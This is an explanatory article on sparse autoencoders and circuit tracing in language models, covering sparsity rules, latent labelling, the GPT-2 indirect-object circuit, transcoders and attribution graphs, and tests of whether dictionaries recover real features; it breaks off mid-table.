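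In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed removing the penalty. Their TopK rule keeps the *k* largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction error. Shrinking a latent no longer brings any benefit. When Bal refitted the strengths in a TopK SAE, they changed by just 0.05%. The rule also lets researchers choose the number of active latents directly, instead of finding a suitable λ by trial and error.

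But TopK uses the same number of latents for a comma as for a word that combines several ideas. BatchTopK instead applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens. With *k* = 50 and 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 50,000 largest latent activations in the batch, so one token might use 10 latents and another 90. agarriga's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* describes BatchTopK as now standard in open-source SAEs, although several of the big public collections use other rules.

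JumpReLU, which Google DeepMind chose, also lets the number of active latents vary. It gives each latent its own threshold, sets values below the threshold to zero, and leaves higher values unchanged. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 leaves a 3 at 3, whereas an ordinary ReLU with a constant of −1 also removes small values but turns the 3 into a 2. The penalty, called the L0 penalty, is λ times the number of active latents, whatever their strength. In the example above, the loss with the latent on becomes (2 − *f*₁)² + λ, which is lowest when *f*₁ is exactly 2, so the penalty can switch a latent off but cannot shrink it.

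The drawback is that a count has no slope for training to follow, so researchers have to approximate one. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, consider JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives. They also added a penalty for latents that fire too often, and an aggressive version of it eliminated every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens.

Latents can also stop firing altogether. A latent that never activates has no effect on the reconstruction, so training doesn't change it and it stays dead. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, the share of dead latents rose with size, from about 2% of 1 million to 35% of 4 million and 65% of 34 million. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only around four times as many working latents, about 12 million.

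Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. TopK alone does not prevent dead latents, because a latent that is never among the top *k* gets no training either. Gao and colleagues added a second loss, which trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss, and had few dead latents even in their largest SAE. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, uses the same loss and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its SAEs.

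The pressure towards sparsity can also stop latents for general concepts from activating when they should. Suppose a model represents both "animal" and "dog" when it processes text about dogs. A dictionary could use two latents for this, or it could include the animal direction in the dog latent and use only that one. The second option gives the same reconstruction with fewer active latents, but the "animal" latent then does not activate on text about dogs. This fault is known as absorption.

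Matryoshka SAEs train several dictionaries nested inside one another. For example, the first thousand latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first ten thousand, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors at every size. A small dictionary has too few latents to give each kind of animal its own, so it learns a general animal latent, which the larger dictionaries include. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes this pattern, in which smaller widths tend to capture coarse latents that many inputs share and larger widths add more specific concepts.

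### How latents get their labels

An SAE produces numbered latents without names. To name one, researchers usually begin with the text that activates it most strongly. For latent 31,164,353 of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, nearly all of this text refers to the Golden Gate Bridge. Some text about other bridges and tourist attractions activates it more weakly.

To label a latent is to claim that a concept is present when the latent fires, and that the latent fires when the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues could check both claims for the Arabic-script latent in their one-layer model because software can recognize Arabic letters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. The second claim held less well. For example, the latent did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-",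 where another Arabic latent fired instead.

The second claim is much harder to test for abstract concepts, because the test requires a fair sample of all the text about the concept. Templeton and colleagues did only a basic check, using the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, with any English removed. The bridge latent was the most active one every time.

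Nobody can read examples for millions of latents, so language models now write most of the labels. A typical procedure, which McDougall and colleagues use, has two steps:

1. A model reads passages on which the latent fires and others on which it does not, and writes a description of the latent.
2. A model then gets only this description and a shuffled list of passages, and has to pick out those on which the latent fires.

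Mixing in passages where the latent doesn't fire guards against labels that are too broad. Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than the one they studied, rate from 0 to 3 how well a label fitted the text on which a latent fired. This method can't detect that "famous structures" is too broad a label for a Golden Gate Bridge latent, because the label fits every passage about the bridge.

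Bricken and colleagues also tested whether labels predict a latent's effect on the output. They gave Claude a latent's description and asked whether the latent would make particular tokens more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons (guessing would give 50%). Even so, a good score is weak evidence that a latent matches something in the network, because Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) got nearly the same scores from dictionaries with partly random components.

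Researchers can also start with a concept and search for latents that match it. They collect one set of texts that involve the concept and another set that don't, then look for the latents whose average activity differs most between the two. They can also rank the latents active on a single bad response. The Qwen team did this when a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. A Chinese-language latent was highly active, and suppressing it removed the Chinese text.

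Steering like this tests a label on inputs that weren't used to choose it. Templeton and colleagues gave an unusually full example with a latent that fired on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. It also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages, on division by zero, and on invalid inputs to functions, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. They concluded that it represented errors in code. When they increased its activation on a correct program, Sonnet produced a false error message. Setting the activation far below zero on a faulty program made Sonnet predict the output the program would have given without the bug.

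A change in behaviour supports a label only if the label predicts that change. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a latent that makes Qwen3-4B refuse requests. On one test set, steering with their chosen latent raised the model's refusals of unsafe requests from 69% to 95%. Steering with a random latent had a larger effect in the opposite direction, reducing refusals to 2%. The chosen latent also raised refusals of safe requests from 3% to 52%, so it seems to represent refusing rather than recognizing danger.

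### From one layer to a trillion parameters

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on the activations of a one-layer transformer. Many latents represented a context, such as DNA sequences, or a token in a context, such as "the" in mathematical writing. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to "the" in different settings. The team also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and both transformers had a latent for Arabic script. The activations of these two latents had a correlation of 0.91, so at least this latent was not an accident of a single training run.

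"Towards Monosemanticity" measured how much a dictionary missed by replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checking how much the model's prediction loss increased. With 4,096 latents, the increase was 21% of the increase from removing the MLP activations altogether. With 131,072 latents, it was 5.5%.

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues showed that sparse autoencoders also work on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which had been uncertain. The latents they found were much more abstract than those found earlier. The Golden Gate Bridge latent responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Another latent fired on functions that add numbers, even those that do so only by calling another function. When the researchers activated this latent while Sonnet processed a program that multiplies 1 by 2, Sonnet gave the answer 3.

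They also found latents for deception, flattery and dangerous content, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from them, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. The dictionaries were incomplete, and the rarer a concept was in the text, the larger a dictionary had to be to contain a latent for it.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues also trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. Outside researchers could not use these dictionaries with the models, which were private. The same year, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs that outside researchers could use with its open Gemma 2 models. AlphaNeural's *Gemma Scope* page, a copy of the collection's documentation, lists dictionaries with between about 16,000 and 1 million latents. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a dictionary of the smallest size for each of a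 model's 26 layers, for a total of 425,984 latents.

| Source | Model | Latents per dictionary | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer transformer | 512 to 131,072 | L1 |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million | L1 |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million | TopK |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
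| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU, with Matryoshka training |
| *Qwen-Scope*, 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, up to 35 billion parameters | 32,000 to 128,000 | TopK |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3 chat models, up to 8 billion parameters | 16,000 and 65,000 | JumpReLU |

The dictionary of 34 million latents still seems to be the largest with a published size. Blockchain.News' *Largest Sparse Autoencoders Trained on Thousands of Chips* (2026) reports that Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke in February of the largest SAEs to date, but it gives no size, and he may have meant the Sonnet work. Recent public collections have smaller dictionaries but cover more of each model, often every layer.

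The models under study have grown much faster. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes SAEs that Goodfire trained on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. In 2026 the company moved to Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, also from Goodfire, describes collecting 3 billion activations from a single layer, which took up about 33 terabytes. Goodfire could use the resulting latents to steer the model's written reasoning while the model was producing it.

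### Presence and use

Even a large dictionary accounts for only part of each activation. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, and agarriga puts the figure for current SAEs at about 80%. The latents do not represent whatever is in the remainder.

The latents may reflect the text more than the network. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the activations. They still found many latents for single tokens, such as "file" or "nature", so a latent that tracks one word might only show that the word was in the input. They also found some latents for seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as code. But they could make little sense of the latents that went beyond single tokens, which suggests that the richer latents in the trained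 model came from its training.

An active latent also doesn't show what caused it or what it affects, because an SAE learns only from activations. A latent for Texas might be active because the model worked out the state from "Dallas" or because "Texas" appeared earlier in the prompt, and later layers may or may not use it.

McDougall and colleagues partly addressed this by giving some of their SAEs a short final round of training with a loss that also measures how much the reconstruction changes the model's predictions. This favours latents that affect the output, but it does not identify which later parts of the model they connect to. That information is in the model's weights. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary work in which a latent's connections to later parts of the model predicted whether steering with it would change the model's behaviour.

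## How is a circuit traced?

The first detailed circuits in language models were made up of whole attention heads, not latents from a dictionary. Researchers found the connections between the heads by patching.

### A circuit of attention heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. One way to do it is to list the names so far, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the name that is left.

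The team found a circuit of 26 heads, in seven groups, that does roughly this. Each group works at a particular position in the sentence:

| Group | Active at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | First "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
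| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Final "to" | Second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | Final "to" | Varies | Replace the name movers if someone removes them |

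The researchers measured performance by the logit difference, the score that the model gives the right name minus the score it gives the wrong one. Its average was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". They then worked backwards from the output, using a technique they called path patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later part of the network, so it cannot show which later part matters. Path patching tests one connection at a time:

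1. Run the model on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, and record the output of one head.
2. Run the model on the original sentence, but give one later component the recorded output in place of the head's real output. The change can reach that component through the residual stream and the MLPs, but not through other heads.
3. Compute everything after that component as usual, and measure how much the logit difference falls.

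When the later component was the model's final scores, three heads in the last few layers caused a large fall. They gave the right name an attention weight of 0.59 on average. Wang and colleagues named these heads "name movers" after checking that they copy whatever name they attend to. For this check, they calculated what each head would add to the output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

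Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary". A head computes a query at the current position and attends most to the positions whose keys best match it, so the researchers patched the connections from earlier heads to the name movers' queries. Four heads mattered, and patching all four made the name movers attend more to "John". Further experiments showed that these four, called S-inhibition heads, pass on both the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and that the position has more effect.

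Tracing back one more step led to the duplicate token and induction heads. Induction heads usually help a model continue a sequence that it has seen before, but here they help it avoid a name. So a head's usual role is not a reliable guide to what it does in a given circuit.

When the team removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over. A part can therefore be important even if removing it has little effect.

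By itself, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, although it failed stricter tests of completeness. The team also used it to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the right name should make it choose the wrong one more often. When they inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. An extra mention of "John" instead reduced the share to 0.4%.

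### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the patching. A researcher still has to choose the behaviour, prompts that show it, corrupted prompts that do not, and how to divide the network into parts.

ACDC begins with every connection in place and works from the output back to the input. It takes one connection at a time and replaces the information passing along it with information from a corrupted prompt. It then compares the model's new predictions with the original ones using KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. With a threshold of 0.01 and a current divergence of 0.05,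 for example, it would remove a connection that raises the divergence to 0.055 and keep one that raises it to 0.08.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

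The algorithm was less reliable on other tasks. Conmy and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the corrupted prompts, and in one case on the order in which ACDC tested the connections. The order can matter when two heads do the same job. Removing the first one tested has little effect, so ACDC discards it. The other is then essential, and ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit works but includes only one of the two heads that the model uses.

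ACDC is also slow, because it has to run the model again for each connection it tests. Attribution patching estimates the effects instead. It uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − original activation) × gradient

This takes one run on the original prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one backward pass, the calculation used to find gradients in training. These give an estimate for every component at once. Edge attribution patching does the same for connections.

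The estimate can be wrong when the output does not change linearly with the activation. Suppose the output is ReLU(*a* − 2), and the activation *a* is 5 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The output falls from 3 to 0, a change of −3, but the gradient at 5 is 1, so the estimated change is −5 × 1 = −5. Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient at many points between the two prompts. Here the gradient is 1 for three fifths of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.6 and the estimate is −5 × 0.6 = −3. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Michael Hanna and others introduced in 2024, applies this correction to connections throughout a model and needs a few more passes.

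Many automatic methods also treat a circuit as the same at every token position, as Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. This is a problem for components such as the duplicate token heads, whose role is specific to the second "John".

### From heads to latents

Even a correct circuit of heads leaves much unexplained, because a whole head or MLP layer has many unrelated roles in different texts (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025). We can know that an MLP layer matters for a prompt without knowing which of its computations matter.

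Samuel Marks and colleagues build sparse feature circuits from the latents of sparse autoencoders. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers find these circuits. The method requires dictionaries for many places in the model, generally at least one per layer. Researchers weight each latent by how much the model's performance would change if that latent were set to zero, and each connection by the direct effect of one latent on another. Measuring every latent's effect by ablation would require a separate run for each, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects with gradients, which is faster but less accurate.

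Circuit tracing can be applied to grammatical agreement. The verb after "The keys on the cabinet" has to agree with "keys", not the nearer word "cabinet". A circuit can connect a latent for plural subjects to a higher score for "are", which is more informative than a list of important attention heads.

But MLP layers make the connections between SAE latents hard to describe. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1), where *x* and *y* are the strengths of two latents. Turning *x* from 0 to 1 has no effect if *y* is 0 but raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1 if *y* is 1, so no single number describes how strongly *x* affects the neuron.

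### Transcoders

Transcoders deal with this problem by imitating the MLP layer. Whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, a transcoder takes in an MLP layer's input, *x*, and predicts the layer's output:

*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*), and then *ŷ* = *c* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Training a transcoder minimizes ‖MLP(*x*) − *ŷ*‖² and keeps most of the latents in *z* at zero. Each latent reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes to it along another. In the example above, a transcoder could have a latent that fires only when both *x* and *y* are present. Jacob Dunefsky and others used transcoders to trace circuits in 2024.

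The direct connection between two latents in different layers now has a fixed weight, which is the dot product of the direction the earlier latent writes and the direction the later one reads. If the earlier latent writes (1, 2) and the later one reads (0.5, 0.25), the weight is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1. With an activation of 3, the earlier latent adds 3 × 1 = 3 to the later one's input.

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer but can write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer *n* is therefore a sum over latents from layers 1 to *n*:

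*ŷ*ₙ = *D*₁→ₙ*z*₁ + *D*₂→ₙ*z*₂ + … + *D*ₙ→ₙ*z*ₙ

Here *z*ₖ lists the latents that read from layer *k*, and the matrix *D*ₖ→ₙ contains the directions that they write to layer *n*.

Cross-layer transcoders make circuits shorter. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", an 18-layer model should continue with "Denmark". A graph from ordinary transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next, while a graph from a cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with latents from the first layer. On average, paths from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the real model takes the repeated steps, the graph leaves them out.

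Since the weights between latents are the same for every prompt, one might hope to read all of a model's circuits directly from them. Interference gets in the way, because it connects even latents that are never active together. Among the strongest connections of a latent for naming games, Ameisen and colleagues found many with no clear relation to games. They got more sensible connections by adjusting each weight for how often the two latents are active together:

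adjusted weight = weight × average(*a*ₛ*a*ₜ) / average(*a*ₜ)

Here *a*ₛ is the activation of the earlier latent and *a*ₜ is the activation of the later one. This measure has a drawback too, because it underestimates connections through which one latent keeps another inactive. Most circuit tracing avoids the problem by studying one prompt at a time.

### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues start with a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces every MLP layer. Their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, they trained one with 30 million. The 18-layer replacement model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original model predicted with at least 80% confidence.

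A replacement model that is wrong half the time cannot directly explain the original's output, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how much weight each head gives to each position). They also record the number by which each normalization step divides the residual stream to keep its size under control. The local model reuses these numbers instead of computing its own, so the path from one latent to the next contains only multiplication and addition.

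Next, the researchers add an error node at each MLP layer and token position to supply the difference between the original MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction. With these nodes, the local model reproduces the original output exactly. This does not prove that the transcoder is accurate, because the error nodes would make the outputs match however bad the transcoder was.

The researchers then draw the graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes, and the likeliest next tokens. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is the source's activation times the weight between them:

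*A*ₛ→ₜ = *a*ₛ*w*ₛ→ₜ

The weight is a sum over every route from *s* to *t* through the residual stream and the attention heads, excluding routes through other latents, which have edges of their own. Suppose a latent for Dallas has an activation of 4, and a head carries its information to a later position. If the connection would have a strength of 0.5 at full attention and the head's recorded attention is 0.6, the weight is 0.3 and the edge is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. If the target also gets 0.9 from other latents and 0.4 from an error node, its total input is 2.5, and it becomes active if this is above its threshold. The graph attributes 2.1 of the 2.5 to latents, but the other 0.4 can't be traced further back because the error node has no incoming edges. A single backward pass from the target computes all of its incoming edges.

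Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They convert each node's incoming edges into shares that add up to 1, ignoring whether an edge is positive or negative. If one latent provides 60% of the output's input, and another provides half of that latent's input, the second has an influence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% through this path. With the shares in a matrix *A*, the total influence over paths of every length is

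*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This usually leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. For one prompt it left 55 nodes, while a less strict setting left 236.

A person then labels the latents and puts those with similar roles into groups called supernodes. When the 18-layer model had to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", three latents responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, so the researchers grouped the three latents. They also tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method could produce all the groups they needed, so the final diagram depends partly on human judgement.

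Finally, the researchers test the diagram on the original model. They change the activity of a group and check whether later groups and the output change as expected. Some of the agreement is automatic, because their usual procedure fixes activations up to a chosen layer, which rules out unexpected effects before that layer. The effect on the output is more convincing evidence.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

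*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. It might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or through a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

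The graph contained evidence of both. Latents for Dallas and, to a lesser extent, the word "state" activated a Texas group. Latents for "capital" activated another group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and capital-naming groups then raised the score of "Austin", directly and through a group of latents that promote that word. The graph also had a direct edge from Dallas to the "Austin" group, which looks like a memorized shortcut.

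The labels in this diagram are simplifications. The latents in the "Texas" group responded to various subjects connected with the state. None of them simply meant "Texas", but the researchers inferred that together they represented it. One latent in the "Austin" group responded to landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers put it in that group because it strongly promotes the word "Austin".

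To test the diagram, the researchers suppressed one group at a time by setting its latents to a negative multiple of their original values. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "Austin" groups but had little effect on the capital-naming group. The model then gave Albany a probability of 34% and Sacramento 33%, so it still named state capitals but no longer favored the capital of Texas. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the capital-naming group and left the Texas group almost unchanged, which matches the diagram.

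The most direct test swapped one state for another. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California latents. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas group, and activated the California group at twice its usual strength. Haiku then gave Sacramento a probability of 97%.

A memorized link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain this result. The later part of the computation must use information about the state, and it must work for more than one state. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes four more swaps like this one. The table lists all five:

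| Replacement for Texas | Strength of the new latents | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

Places that are not US states needed a much stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the latents for these places fit less naturally into a computation about a state. These interventions show that the model can use a state to find its capital, but they do not measure how much this route and the shortcut each contributed to the original answer.

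### Why did the head attend there?

The numerical example above took the head's attention of 0.6 as given. An attribution graph shows what information a head moves, but not why the head attended to one position rather than another. This omission matters little for the Dallas prompt, but for some other prompts, why the head attended where it did is the main thing to explain.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues found that the graph linked the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer. This is true but unhelpful, because it doesn't show how the model found "Sally" among all the earlier words. Researchers had already explained how an induction head does this in two-layer models, so the newer method explained less here than the older one.

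The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because it attended to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show how Haiku picked out the right option.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, traced the attention itself. Before a head turns its scores into attention weights, each score is the product of the residual stream at the query position, a fixed matrix *M*, and the residual stream at the key position. If sparse autoencoders break both streams into latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs of latents:

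score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ(*v*ᵢ · *Mv*ⱼ) + terms for constants and reconstruction errors

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are the activations of latents at the query and key positions, and *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are their directions. A pair with activations of 2 and 3 and a weight of 0.5 adds 3 to the score. The largest terms show which pairs made the head attend to a position.

Researchers also need to know which heads are responsible for an edge in the graph. This is difficult with transcoders, because information can pass through a different head in every layer. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information crossing five attention layers can skip each one or pass through any of its heads, which gives 13⁵ = 371,293 routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer, so the contribution of each head is easy to calculate.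 However, edges now have to pass through the original MLP layers, so the contributions there are no longer exactly linear.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method revealed two steps much like those in an induction circuit. Heads at "Sally" attended to the title before it and recorded that this was the name of an aunt. At the final "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" latents from these heads' input at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they held the other heads' attention fixed. This suggests that other heads were compensating, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

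For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" latents on the option containing 1945. The researchers suppressed these latents on that option and added them to the others, which confirmed that the latents mattered. But they could not determine how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the earlier steps.

A less expected result came from asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the colour in the question was right, and others when it was wrong. The researchers found no clear sign that Haiku first recalled a banana's colour and then compared it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" latents with "red" ones in the heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads helped to check simple sums.

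This method explains a head's scores but doesn't fully explain its attention weights, which depend on how the scores at all positions compare. A head may attend to a word because that word matches well or because every other word matches badly. Kamath and colleagues could inspect the other positions by hand but had no automatic way to find the ones that mattered.

Researchers can also simplify a model's attention before tracing its circuits. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 with additional training that removes most attention between positions. Its graphs needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than those of ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attention-related effects. However, the graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may compute the same answers differently.

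### Tools and other kinds of model

Anthropic did not release its transcoders for Claude, but in May 2025 it released software for making attribution graphs of open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) also announced a website, run by Neuronpedia, where anyone can explore the graphs without writing code. Hanna and colleagues describe the software library, which works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, while the largest in earlier open-source work had 2 billion. The library makes a graph from a single prompt, whereas previous tools required a dataset and a way to measure performance on it. It can also edit latents to test a graph. Users have to supply the transcoders.

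*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders and labelling their latents. The software makes graphs with the same library and still treats attention patterns as fixed. Its developers list tracing attention as an important next step.

Researchers have also begun to trace circuits in models that process images. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, which turns a picture into 256 image tokens and processes them with the text. They trained a transcoder for each of the 34 layers and built attribution graphs much as for text. Labelling the latents was harder because image tokens are not readable words, so they collected the images that activated each latent most strongly and mapped which parts of them the model's image encoder attended to. Latents that combined visual and verbal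 concepts appeared only in the later layers.

Yang and colleagues tested their circuits by changing latents and by copying parts of one circuit into another, using the version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. Their tests are therefore better evidence about this replacement model than about Gemma itself. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, intervened in the original Haiku. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. These models run many times to produce one image, so each graph covers a single step for a single prompt.

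## Do sparse autoencoders find what the network really represents?

An attribution graph consists mostly of latents, so it can be no better than the dictionary they come from. If the latents in a "Texas" group match nothing that the network represents, an arrow into that group explains little. Nobody has a list of a real network's correct features to check a dictionary against, so researchers have tested SAEs on artificial data whose features they chose themselves. They have also tested dictionaries and networks with random parts, which should do much worse than fully trained ones on any good test.

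### Recovering hidden features

Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space. Each feature was a random direction, and each activation was the sum of about 20 features at varying strengths. The researchers trained four kinds of SAE on these activations. Each SAE had the correct number of latents, 3,200, and the correct number active at once, about 20. They then used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, to find the latent closest to each true feature.

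| SAE design | Recovered, all features equally common | Recovered, realistic frequencies | Explained variance, realistic frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 71% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% | 71% |

In the realistic version, the most common features were active in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 per million. The SAEs found common features and missed rare ones, as we should expect, since their training rewards reconstruction. The most common 8% of features account for more than half of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%, so ignoring the rest barely affects an SAE's reconstruction.

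Explained variance was the same for all four designs, although TopK had found about five times as many features as the others. The 65–80% of variance that SAEs typically explain in language models is therefore weak evidence about how many of the network's features they contain.

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK had a close latent (similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features, even though it explained about 67% of the variance, so rarity can't explain why it missed the rest. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every activation leaves training less freedom to settle on a wrong solution, but they found no sign of this advantage on real activations.

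The test is also unusually crowded, with 20 features active at once in only 100 dimensions. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so the other 19 active features add noise of about 0.1 × √19 ≈ 0.4 to the reading of a feature whose own strength is about 1. The same number of features would add only about 0.09 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. But real activations may contain more active features, and correlated ones, which should make recovery harder. So the test shows that an SAE can reconstruct well with mostly wrong latents, but the 7–9% figure is not an estimate for language models.

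### Dictionaries with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built dictionaries that ought to be bad. They trained SAEs on the middle of Gemma-2-2B but restricted some of the weights:

- With a *frozen decoder*, each latent writes in a fixed random direction, and training can only change when it fires.
- With a *frozen encoder*, each latent reads along a fixed random direction, and training can only change its threshold and what it writes.
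- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start.

They compared these with an ordinary SAE on standard tests. The probing test picks the single latent that best predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and measures its accuracy (guessing gives 0.5). In the editing test, they tried to change one fact, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan, without changing others, such as the language people speak in Paris.

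| Dictionary (BatchTopK) | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
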